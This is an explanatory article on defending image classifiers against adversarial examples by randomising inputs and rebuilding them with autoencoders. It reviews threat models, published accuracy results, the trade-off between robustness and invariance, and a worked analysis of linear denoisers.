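# Rebuilding randomised inputs with autoencoders as a defence against adversarial examples

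## What is a reconstructor for, and where does it sit in the pipeline?

Rebuilding randomised inputs with an autoencoder is a way to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. The defence adds two steps before the classifier. First, a random operation, such as adding noise or masking pixels, disrupts the attacker's changes but also damages the ordinary content of the image. A neural network, called the reconstructor, is then meant to restore the ordinary content without restoring the attacker's changes.

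*Purification* means any method that removes an attacker's changes from an input before classification. It leaves the classifier unchanged, and *NADD* (2026) contrasts this with adversarial training, which changes how the classifier learns. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) divide the life of a machine-learning system into five stages and put purification in the last, when the system is already answering queries and the defender controls only the inputs. Much of purification's appeal is that the owner of a finished classifier can add it without retraining the classifier.

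### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They suggested that these inputs are too rare to turn up in a test set but lie close to virtually every test image, which would explain how a classifier can score well and still be easy to fool.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved each input value up or down by 0.007, using the gradient of the classifier's loss to choose the direction that would increase the error. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A step of 0.007 matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record,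 and a person sees no change.

The attacker's change is the perturbation, written δ, so a clean image x becomes x + δ. Without some limit on δ the problem would be meaningless, since an attacker could simply paste in a picture of a gibbon. Papers set the limit with a norm, a measure of the total size of δ:

- L1 adds up the absolute changes to all pixels: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²).
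- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel: ‖δ‖∞ = max|δᵢ|.

The choice of norm determines which changes to an image count as small. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 pixels). Changing every pixel by 0.007 gives an L-infinity size of 0.007, an L2 size of 0.196 and an L1 size of about 5.5. Changing one pixel by 0.196 gives a size of 0.196 under all three norms. An L-infinity limit of 0.01 allows only the first change, an L1 limit of 1 allows only the second, and any L2 limit allows both or neither. A claim of robustness therefore holds only for the stated norm and size. Most of the literature uses L-infinity and L2, but *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines the L1 case for an autoencoder defence.

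### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence exists and attacks the bare classifier. A grey-box attacker knows the design of the defence but not its trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows the whole pipeline, including its parameters, but not the random draws that the defence makes at test time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, grant this attacker the distribution of those draws but not their values. *PurSAMERE* (2026) considers a stronger attacker who also knows the random generators. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence under test, so an oblivious attacker cannot mount one.

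These names vary between papers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) uses zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries, which match the three above fairly well. *Adversarial Examples*, the survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), reserves "black-box" for an attacker with no access to the classifier, while other papers use it for one who has the classifier and lacks only the defence. The "grey-box" attacker in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) knows nothing about the defence, and so is oblivious in the sense used here. Knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the defence are separate scales, as *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) sets out, so a single label such as "grey-box" cannot specify both. It is worth checking which attacker each robustness figure was measured against before comparing them.

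### The autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input through a restricted internal representation. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014), an early test of autoencoders as a defence, uses a small one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. The autoencoder's layers hold 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 numbers.

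The first half, the encoder, turns the 784 pixel values into 128 numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The 128 numbers are the restricted representation. They cannot hold an arbitrary image of 784 pixels, so the network has to use them to encode patterns that many training images share, such as the path of a pen stroke. The second half, the decoder, expands the 128 numbers back into 784 pixels. Besides using a narrow middle layer, one can restrict the representation by penalising large changes in it when the input changes slightly.

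Training compares output with input. If r stands for the whole network and x₁ to x_N are the training images, the usual loss is the mean squared error,

(1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − r(xᵢ)‖₂²,

and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. The process needs no class labels. A denoising autoencoder differs in one respect: its input is a randomly corrupted copy t(x), its target is still the clean x, and its loss is therefore ‖x − r(t(x))‖₂². Such a network has practised exactly the repair that a randomised input calls for.

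### The pipeline and its two requirements

Let t be the randomiser, r the reconstructor and f the classifier. The whole system then computes

f(r(t(x))).

To be useful, this defence must meet two requirements. For a clean image x, the rebuilt image r(t(x)) must be close to x, or the classifier f will lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. For every perturbation δ within the limit, f must classify r(t(x + δ)) correctly for nearly all random draws of t.

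Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee robustness to attack. If t does nothing and r copies its input, for example, r reconstructs clean images perfectly, but the attacker's perturbation δ reaches the classifier f unchanged. The training loss of a plain or denoising autoencoder does not depend on f, the correct class or δ, so a low loss does not show that f will classify an attacked image correctly.

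The gap remains even when the rebuilt version of an attacked image is close to the clean original. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If n inputs each carry an error of size ε, the weights have average magnitude m, and every error has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by εmn. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and every error has magnitude 0.007, aligned errors move the sum by about 10.5, while errors with random signs mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.03. Mean squared error gives both cases the same score because it measures only the size of the errors the reconstructor leaves behind, while the classifier's output also depends on their direction. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) addresses this by measuring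 distance in the classifier's internal features instead of in pixels.

Training objectives show the same separation. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) keeps the classifier fixed and trains the autoencoder on the sum of the classification loss under the worst perturbation and the reconstruction error on clean images. It includes the reconstruction error because training only on the classification loss under attack can lower clean accuracy. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) likewise trains its masked autoencoder with one loss for removing perturbations and another for preserving content.

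Faithful reconstruction gives a white-box attacker some help. Athalye and colleagues point out that when a preprocessing step g satisfies g(x) ≈ x, an attacker who cannot compute its gradient can treat g as the identity and use the classifier's gradient instead. The approximation is rough, but it is usually good enough over many small steps.

### Three arrangements that papers often mix

Some defences called autoencoder purification contain no randomiser. The 2019 system just described, for example, computes f(r(x)). It always rebuilds a given image the same way, so a white-box attacker can test an attack on an exact copy of the pipeline and know the outcome in advance.

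Others apply the random step first, computing f(r(t(x))). *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) does this repeatedly. It adds Gaussian noise to the current image, passes the noisy copy through a denoising autoencoder, measures how far the output is from the current image, and changes the image slightly to reduce that distance. Adding a random resize and rotation at the start gave slightly worse results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, because the harm from distorting the image outweighed the benefit of disrupting the attacker's pattern. Purifiers built on diffusion models also randomise first and then rebuild, adding noise to an image in a forward process and removing it in a reverse process.

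Other defences put the randomness inside the reconstructor. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023) adds Gaussian noise z to the output of the encoder e before passing it to the decoder d, so the pipeline is f(d(e(x) + z)). MagNet, a defence from 2017, can instead draw one autoencoder at random from a collection.

The effect of the noise depends on where it is added. Noise added before r acts on the perturbation before any learned layer has processed it. If noise is added after the encoder, the encoder may already have turned a faint pixel pattern into a large shift in the representation, which small noise may not hide. Results for one arrangement are therefore weak evidence about another. In particular, a good result for f(r(x)) is no evidence that the randomiser t in f(r(t(x))) helps. Testing that requires running the same reconstructor with and without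 t.

### The warning of 2014

Gu and Rigazio tried noise and autoencoders as separate remedies. Their attack raised the error rates of four digit classifiers from between 0.9% and 2% to almost 100%. Blurring the attacked digits let the convolutional classifier label more than half of them correctly, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on clean digits. Adding noise corrected fewer, and neither method brought the error rate close to its original level.

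Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder to map adversarial digits back to their originals and clean digits to themselves. It removed at least 90% of the adversarial errors, even when the attacked digits came from a different classifier than its training examples did. Because this autoencoder was trained on adversarial examples, the 90% figure is not evidence for one trained only on clean data. Gu and Rigazio also trained a denoising autoencoder on clean digits with Gaussian noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it left errors of 4.9% to 11.5% on attacked digits, only somewhat worse than the first autoencoder. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors rose to between 10% and about 16%.

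Then they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one network. The table gives the results for the autoencoder trained on each classifier's own adversarial examples. Distortion is their measure of the average change per pixel that the attack needed, so a lower number means the network was easier to attack.

| Classifier | Error on clean digits, alone → with autoencoder | Error on digits attacked through the classifier alone, before → after autoencoder | Distortion needed, classifier alone → combined network |
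|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100-100-10 | 1.77% → 2.1% | 99.9% → 2.3% | 0.084 → 0.049 |
| Fully connected, 200-200-10 | 1.65% → 1.9% | 99.9% → 2.2% | 0.087 → 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400-10 | 2.0% → 2.1% | 99.6% → 2.7% | 0.098 → 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.90% → 1.1% | 100% → 2.6% | 0.095 → 0.038 |

The defence barely changed accuracy on clean inputs, and an oblivious attacker almost always failed. But a white-box attacker could fool the combined network with about 40% to 60% of the distortion needed to fool the classifier alone, so by that measure the defence made things worse. Gu and Rigazio suggest that an autoencoder trained without the classification objective has more blind spots for that objective. They reported the same weakness in the denoising autoencoder and attributed it to imperfect training.

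The experiment was small. It used simple networks and handwritten digits, and it measured average distortion, whereas later papers would report accuracy at a fixed distortion limit. It also had no randomiser in front of the autoencoder, so it does not show that f(r(t(x))) must fail in the same way. But the reasoning behind it applies more generally, because an attacker who can send the error signal back through the classifier can usually send it back through any preprocessing. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the remedy was to train the whole network end to end. They added a penalty on each layer's sensitivity to its input, which raised the distortion the attack needed to between 0.102 and 0.107, but the attack still succeeded on every digit.

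Later papers repeat the warning. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2017) defeated MagNet with only slightly more distortion. It also used an existing attack, without modification, to break APE-GAN, a related defence that rebuilds inputs with a different kind of generative network. *Keep It Real* (2025) found a purification paper that had tested its improved defence only against the attack that broke the previous one. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, an adaptive attack on 60 pages of the sort an AI agent reads cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added noise. Neither defence has a reconstructor, so these figures show how little the random or lossy step achieves alone once the attacker knows about it.

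## Why does random preprocessing lower clean accuracy, and what can restore it?

A randomiser acts on the whole of x + δ, so it alters the image as well as the perturbation. It usually has to make large changes, too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and many papers limit the perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest perturbation within that limit has an L2 norm of about 1.7. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically has an L2 norm of about 13.9, eight times as large. Noise that strong can drown out δ, but it also obscures much of the image.

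### What the common randomisers do

Gaussian noise is the simplest randomiser. It adds an independent draw from a normal distribution to every pixel value, and the standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resize a 299 by 299 pixel photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels and place it at random inside a 331-pixel frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. An attacker computes the perturbation δ for particular pixel positions, and resizing and padding move the pixels away from those positions. Xie and colleagues keep the range of sizes narrow because a wide range would lower clean accuracy too much.

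Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested three random methods that discard more of the image:

- Cropping takes 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. Each square covers about 16% of the picture.
- Pixel dropping deletes each pixel value with probability 0.5, and total-variation minimisation then fills the image back in.
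- Quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean training photographs. For each 5-by-5 patch of the input it finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million and picks one of them at random.

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns of an image, so a smooth image has a low value. If M is 1 at the pixel values that remain and 0 elsewhere, the filling-in step looks for the image z that minimises

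‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term keeps z close to the surviving pixels and the second keeps it smooth. This method already has the form f(r(t(x))): the deletion is t, and the minimisation is a reconstructor with no learned parameters.

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak randomisers into one defence, called BaRT. It picks several transformations, gives each random settings and applies them in random order. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) sorts the transformations into ten groups, including noise, JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and colour changes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences as n!/(n − k)! when k transformations are chosen from n. Choosing five out of ten gives 30,240 sequences, before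 counting the random settings.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested six of the 25 transformations they count in the full BaRT. One deletes a random share of the image's frequency components, from none to 95%.

The table gives the clean accuracy of each method. The noise and BaRT figures come from Gao and colleagues, the resizing figures from Xie and colleagues, and the rest from Guo and colleagues. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset.

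| Randomiser | Test images | Classifier trained on randomised images? | Clean accuracy, without → with randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet | Yes | about 76% → 67% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.50 | ImageNet | Yes | about 76% → 57% |
| Resizing and padding | ImageNet, correctly classified images only | No | 100% → 97.3% to 99.3% |
| Cropping | ImageNet | Yes | about 76% → 65.4% |
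| Pixel dropping with total-variation minimisation | ImageNet | Yes | about 76% → 66.3% |
| Quilting | ImageNet | Yes | about 76% → 69.7% |
| BaRT, up to six transformations | ImageNette | Yes | 96.9% → above 90% |

Resizing and padding lowers clean accuracy only slightly here because it enlarges the image by about 10% at most. Xie and colleagues tested only images that all four of their classifiers had labelled correctly. Their result therefore leaves out any images that the randomiser happens to correct, so if anything it overstates the loss.

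A randomiser lowers clean accuracy much more at greater strength. In *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) tuned each randomiser to undo as many attacks as possible, regardless of its effect on clean images. Mild settings were enough against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. Resizing CIFAR-10 images to between 28 and 32 pixels kept 97.6% of the correct answers on clean images. Against FGSM, the one-step gradient attack behind the panda example, the best setting shrank the images to between 20 and 25 pixels and kept only 81.9%. The drop was larger with uniform noise, where noise of up to 7 grey levels out of 255 kept 97.8% of the correct answers and noise of up to 40 levels kept 47.3%.

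### Why the accuracy falls

Random preprocessing lowers clean accuracy partly because of distribution shift. A classifier learns its decision boundaries from clean images, and these may be badly placed for t(x), which comes from a different distribution. Guo and colleagues saw signs of this when they applied their methods to an ordinary classifier without retraining it. Cropping gave the best results on attacked images, which they attribute partly to the classifier having been trained on random crops. Quilting, which produces images unlike anything in the training set, severely reduced clean accuracy.

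Gao and colleagues report a cleaner measurement in their appendix. With noise of σ = 0.25 added, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 14.7% of clean images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. After further training on noisy images, it reached 77.9%. The noisy images evidently still held most of the information needed to classify them, but the original classifier could not use it.

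The rest of the loss comes partly from information that the randomiser destroys and partly from the spread of outputs over random draws. With t in front of the classifier, one image produces a distribution of outputs instead of a single output, and if the image lies near a decision boundary, some draws land on the wrong side.

Kou and colleagues followed this process on MNIST with pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with random nearby ones. They made 100 random versions of each digit and recorded the classifier's class scores for each version. Without deflection, each digit's scores form a single point. As the number of deflections grows, the point spreads into a cloud, and for some clean digits most of the cloud moves to a wrong class. A majority vote over the 100 versions labelled 78% of the clean 8s correctly, although the classifier had labelled all of these 8s correctly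 without deflection. The same vote correctly labelled 24% of the attacked 8s.

Some clean 8s turned into 2s and 3s, as did attacked 8s after deflection. Kou and colleagues measured the distances between the clouds and found that clean and attacked digits of the same class became more alike as deflection increased. The clouds of different classes were still distinguishable at 300 deflections but not at 800, which means the randomiser had by then removed the differences between the digits.

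### Four ways to win the accuracy back

Retraining the classifier on randomised images deals with the shift directly. It raised accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%. But the owner then has to retrain the classifier for every new randomiser, whereas the main practical advantage of purification is that it leaves the classifier unchanged.

Voting works without changing the classifier. The owner runs the classifier on many random versions of the input and takes the most common answer. Gao and colleagues use 500 versions in their main experiments. A variant averages the predictions instead. When Guo and colleagues averaged quilting with ten separate total-variation reconstructions, clean accuracy rose from 70.1% with quilting alone to 72.4%. Voting reduces the effect of an unlucky draw, but it cannot help when the classifier assigns most draws of an image to the same wrong class. This is why the 47.3%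 in Kou and colleagues' noise experiment is so low despite a vote over 50 draws.

Kou and colleagues proposed replacing the vote with a small second classifier. For each class, they turn the scores from the random draws into a smoothed histogram. The second classifier learns from all the histograms together which true class usually produces them. For example, if randomised 6s often score highly as 5s but with a characteristic tail, it can learn to classify that shape as a 6. The second classifier trains only on clean images, and 1,000 were enough on MNIST.

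The table compares voting with the random-forest version, which averages many decision trees, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is measured only on images that the undefended classifier labelled correctly, and attacked accuracy only on images where the attack had succeeded. With no defence, the figures would therefore be 100% and 0%.

| Randomiser, and the attack it was tuned for | Clean images, vote → forest | Attacked images, vote → forest |
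|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 40 levels, FGSM | 47.3% → 73.8% | 16.9% → 28.8% |
| 60 pixel deflections, FGSM | 75.9% → 85.2% | 36.4% → 38.3% |
| Resizing to 20–25 pixels and padding, FGSM | 81.9% → 88.7% | 39.6% → 41.1% |
| Noise up to 7 levels, DeepFool | 97.8% → 98.6% | 91.4% → 93.0% |
| 20 pixel deflections, DeepFool | 93.5% → 94.5% | 91.1% → 92.2% |
| Resizing to 28–32 pixels and padding, DeepFool | 97.6% → 97.9% | 91.3% → 91.9% |

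The forest improves accuracy most where the vote is least accurate. In the first row, 26.5% of the clean images were misclassified by the vote, but their scores still contained enough information for the forest to classify them correctly.

These percentages somewhat overstate the defence's clean accuracy, because they leave out images that the bare classifier got wrong. For one case on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Kou and colleagues also report results for those images. Combining the two groups of images from their figures gives a clean accuracy of about 54% for voting and 66.5% for the forest, against 78.9% with no defence. The forest therefore recovers roughly half of the accuracy lost to the randomiser.

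The method also needs 50 to 100 classifier runs per image, and it does not always beat voting. On MNIST with mild noise, the forest recovered 93.1% of the DeepFool examples, while voting recovered 99.3%. Kou and colleagues left attacks that use full knowledge of the defence to future work, so the attacked column covers only attackers unaware of the defence.

A reconstructor acts before f, making r(t(x)) look like the clean images on which f was trained. This addresses the shift without altering f. It can also reduce the spread if it maps different random versions of x to nearly the same image. The reconstructor uses every pixel of t(x), whereas the distribution classifier receives only f's class scores, which omit most of the image's detail. However, a reconstructor introduces errors of its own, and it can only infer detail that t has destroyed from what images usually look like.

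The experiments use different datasets, randomisers and attacks, so we cannot rank the four remedies from their results. However, the results suggest that voting alone is not enough to restore clean accuracy when the randomiser is strong.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues argue that every one of these repairs also tends to undo the protection. They call a classifier F *invariant* to a randomiser if

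F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every random draw of t.

A classifier F that is invariant to the preprocessing t loses no clean accuracy. But the invariance also covers attacked inputs, so F(t(x + δ)) = F(x + δ). Any perturbation that fools the undefended classifier therefore fools the defended one, and the attacker can ignore t. This part of the argument does not depend on any assumptions about images or noise.

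Real classifiers are only partly invariant, so Gao and colleagues tested what happens as invariance grows. They put up to six BaRT transformations in front of an ImageNette classifier and attacked the whole pipeline with perturbations of up to 8/255. Then they trained the classifier further on transformed images and repeated the attack. Clean accuracy rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Protection fell a long way before training restored most of the clean accuracy, so stopping the training early was not a good compromise.

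They repeated the test with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, using a targeted attack, which succeeded only if the classifier gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, before → after further training | Attack success, before → after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
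| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

The low attack success rates before training are of little use to a defender. A ten-class classifier with 10% to 15% accuracy barely responds to the content of its input, so an attacker has little influence over its output. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness of such defences to the errors that randomness introduces.

The results after training are less unfavourable to the defence than the BaRT result. At σ = 0.25, the targeted attack still failed on about 70% of images, and clean accuracy was 77.9%. It is hard to say how much protection remained, because an attacker who would accept any wrong label would succeed more often, and the table has no undefended classifier for comparison. But adding noise and training on it may well make the classifier itself somewhat robust, and certified smoothing builds on that combination.

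BaRT gives a reason to trust later re-evaluations more than a defence's original evaluation. Raff and colleagues reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that figure far too optimistic, because the attack used to measure it approximated the gradients poorly.

The trade-off does not conflict with two results above, because Gao and colleagues consider a white-box attacker and those results involve a different one. Kou and colleagues' second classifier improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and Guo and colleagues found that retraining made all their transformations much more effective against attacks. Both teams computed these perturbations on an ordinary classifier, without the randomiser, so the perturbations may fail simply because the pipeline differs from the one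 they were made for.

### A worked example with one number per input

Gao and colleagues also give an example small enough to calculate by hand. Each input is a single number x, and its class y is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The classifier outputs the sign of x, and the attacker may move x by up to ε. Their theorem uses ε = 1, but the effects are easier to see with a weaker attacker, ε = 0.5.

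Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With no defence, an input from class +1 gets the right label when x > 0, which has probability Φ(1) = 84.1%. The attacker lowers x by 0.5, so the label stays right only when the original x > 0.5, which has probability Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. Class −1 has the same figures by symmetry.

Adding a randomiser, t(x) = x + θ, where θ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, shifts inputs to the right by 1 on average and increases the variance of each class to 2. Class +1 now has its centre at 2, and the classifier labels Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of it correctly. Class −1 has its centre at 0, exactly on the boundary, so the classifier mislabels half of it. The average accuracy is 71.1%. Under attack, accuracy falls to 85.6% for class +1 and 36.2% for class −1, an average of 60.9%.

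The defender can correct the shift by subtracting 1, so the classifier outputs the sign of x + θ − 1. The classes are again centred at −1 and +1, but each has variance 2. Clean accuracy is Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, and accuracy under attack is Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%.

Finally, the defender can take a majority vote over many draws of θ. For a fixed x, the values x + θ − 1 scatter evenly around x, so more than half of them have the same sign as x. With enough votes, the answer is always the sign of x, so the system is equivalent to the undefended classifier.

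The results in the table are all calculated from Gao and colleagues' formulas. The third column shows their measure of robustness, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that are still classified correctly under attack.

| System | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
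| Randomised | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Randomised, shift corrected | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Shift corrected, with a majority vote over very many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The randomiser lowers clean accuracy by 13 points. Correcting the shift recovers about 5 of these points, and voting recovers the other 8. The whole loss is recoverable because the system can draw θ any number of times and average out the noise.

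Judged by the third column, the randomiser helps, and each repair removes some of the benefit. But the noise alone already makes the classifier mislabel many inputs that the attacker could have made it get wrong, so these no longer count as attack successes. The fourth column is the relevant one for an owner who wants correct labels, and the bare classifier does best there.

The theorem states that, in this setting, the share of correct answers that survive attack strictly falls as the defended classifier becomes more invariant. At ε = 1, however, this share falls only because clean accuracy rises. All four systems in the table classify exactly 50% of attacked inputs correctly, and the surviving share is that 50% divided by clean accuracy. Noise pulls accuracy towards 50%, the level of random guessing, so it helps only a classifier that was doing worse than that. Against a stronger attacker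 (ε = 1.5), for example, the undefended classifier is right on 30.9% of attacked inputs, and the randomised one with its shift corrected is right on 36.2%.

### What this implies for a reconstructor

The shift correction in the example is a very simple reconstructor. It computes r(z) = z − 1, which removes the randomiser's average effect and leaves the classifier f unchanged. Retraining f to move its boundary from 0 to 1 would give the same answers.

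They also fail in the same way. For an attacked input,

r(t(x + δ)) = x + δ + θ − 1 = r(t(x)) + δ.

If the reconstructor r undoes the randomiser t equally well for clean and perturbed inputs, it passes the perturbation on to the classifier at full size. The defence then adds nothing, because the full system behaves like the original classifier and has the same weaknesses.

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues apply this reasoning to DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier. They compare its first step, which adds noise, to the randomised system, and its second step, which removes the noise, to the corrected one. They conclude that a perfect second step would leave no added robustness. They could not test this because attacking one batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware, and attacking a single ImageNet image required more memory than they had.

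The conclusion depends on what "perfect" means. If the second step turns a noisy copy of x + δ back into x + δ, the pipeline is invariant and the conclusion follows. If it turns that copy into x, the pipeline still gives the same output as the classifier alone on clean images but not on attacked ones, so the argument does not apply.

The one-number example cannot represent that second possibility. An attacked value of 0.3 is identical to an ordinary clean value of 0.3, so no reconstructor could recognise it as attacked. The best attack is also the same for every draw of θ, so hiding the draw does not hinder the attacker. Images may differ in both respects. A perturbed photograph may be distinguishable from natural ones, and a perturbation that works for one crop may fail for another, although an attacker can average gradients over many draws to find one that works for most. A nonlinear network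 that has learned what images look like could treat x and δ very differently. The theorem covers only a threshold on a single noisy number, so it cannot be used to determine whether such a network will do so.

One way forward that Gao and colleagues suggest is a defence whose randomness changes the classifier's answers only on adversarial inputs. To achieve this, a reconstructor would have to restore the ordinary content that t removed without restoring the perturbation δ. A network trained only on clean images would have to learn to do this without ever seeing a perturbation.

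## Why would a network trained only on clean data leave the perturbation out?

The manifold argument is the usual reason to expect that a network trained only on clean images will remove perturbations. Almost every setting of 784 pixels looks like static, and only a tiny share looks like a handwritten digit. A few small changes to a digit, such as tilting it or thickening the pen, produce another plausible digit, but most produce a digit with specks on it. The plausible images therefore lie on or near a curved surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient has no particular reason to stay on this surface. If the reconstructor can produce only images on the surface, its output should lack most of the perturbation.

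The argument fails if the reconstructor simply learns to copy its input, which *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives as the reason for restricting autoencoders. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed how denoising supplies the restriction. For weak Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the loss of a denoising autoencoder is approximately the average over clean images of

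‖r(x) − x‖₂² + σ²‖J(x)‖².

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each output pixel with respect to each input pixel, and ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. The first term rewards accurate copying, and the second penalises any change in the output when the input changes. In directions where clean images never vary, r can keep its output constant without copying them any worse, so it becomes flat in those directions. Along the manifold, the output has to change with the input, because otherwise r would give different digits the same output.

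The network removes the perturbation as a side effect of discarding directions in which clean images do not vary, so how much it removes depends on the perturbation's direction.

### A linear autoencoder keeps some directions and drops the rest

The side effect is easiest to calculate for a linear autoencoder with k numbers in its middle layer. Under squared error, the best such network performs principal component analysis: it finds the k perpendicular directions in which clean images vary most and discards all others. If the columns of U are these directions, each of length 1, and m is the average image, then

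r(x) = m + UUᵀ(x − m), and so r(x + δ) = r(x) + UUᵀδ.

The output contains, at full size, the part of δ that lies in the k directions, and nothing of the rest.

With 784 pixels and k = 50, a perturbation in a random direction has its squared length spread evenly, on average, over all 784 directions. The network keeps 50 of those directions, and so keeps 50/784 of the squared length, or about 6.4%. The fraction of the length it keeps is the square root of this, about 25%. If the perturbation lies entirely within the 50 directions, the network keeps all of it.

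The benefit depends on the classifier and on what the attacker knows. Suppose a linear classifier has weights w that point in a random direction, and the attacker may choose any δ of a given L2 length. An oblivious attacker points δ along w, and the projection cuts the effect on the classifier's output to about 6.4% of its original size. A white-box attacker points δ along UUᵀw, the part of w inside the 50 directions, and keeps about 25% of the original effect. If w lies entirely inside the 50 directions, the projection hinders neither attacker. A trained classifier probably falls between these cases, since the differences between digits should lie more within the 50 directions than a random vector does.

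### A denoiser gives each direction its own gain

A denoising autoencoder shrinks directions by degrees instead of keeping or dropping them. Consider one principal direction, in which the clean data have mean 0 and variance s², and let the randomiser add noise of variance σ². A linear denoiser multiplies the noisy value a + n by a gain g. Its expected squared error is

E[(a − g(a + n))²] = (1 − g)²s² + g²σ².

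The first term is the content lost through shrinking and the second is the noise that gets through. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the best gain,

g = s²/(s² + σ²).

If the data are Gaussian, no nonlinear denoiser has a lower expected error than the best linear one. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, derived the same gain by analysing gradient descent in a linear network, where g is the product of an encoder weight and a decoder weight. Their equations matched simulations exactly and training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 approximately.

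| Variance of the clean data, s² | Gain at σ² = 0.01 | Gain at σ² = 0.25 | Gain at σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The network multiplies everything in a given direction by the same gain g. An attacked value a + δ + n comes out as ga + gδ + gn, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the content. The denoiser can therefore protect only by shrinking some directions more than others.

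For example, suppose clean data has variance 1 in direction A and 0.01 in direction B, and a linear classifier computes a + 10b from the components a and b in those directions. A typical clean output is about 1.4 in size, and both directions contribute equally to it. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.3 can move the output by 3.0, almost entirely through b. If a denoiser built for noise of variance σ² = 0.25 is placed before the classifier, the classifier in effect computes 0.80a + 0.38b. Leaving aside the remaining noise, a typical clean output is now 0.80, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.27. The strongest attack therefore falls from about twice the typical output to a third of it.

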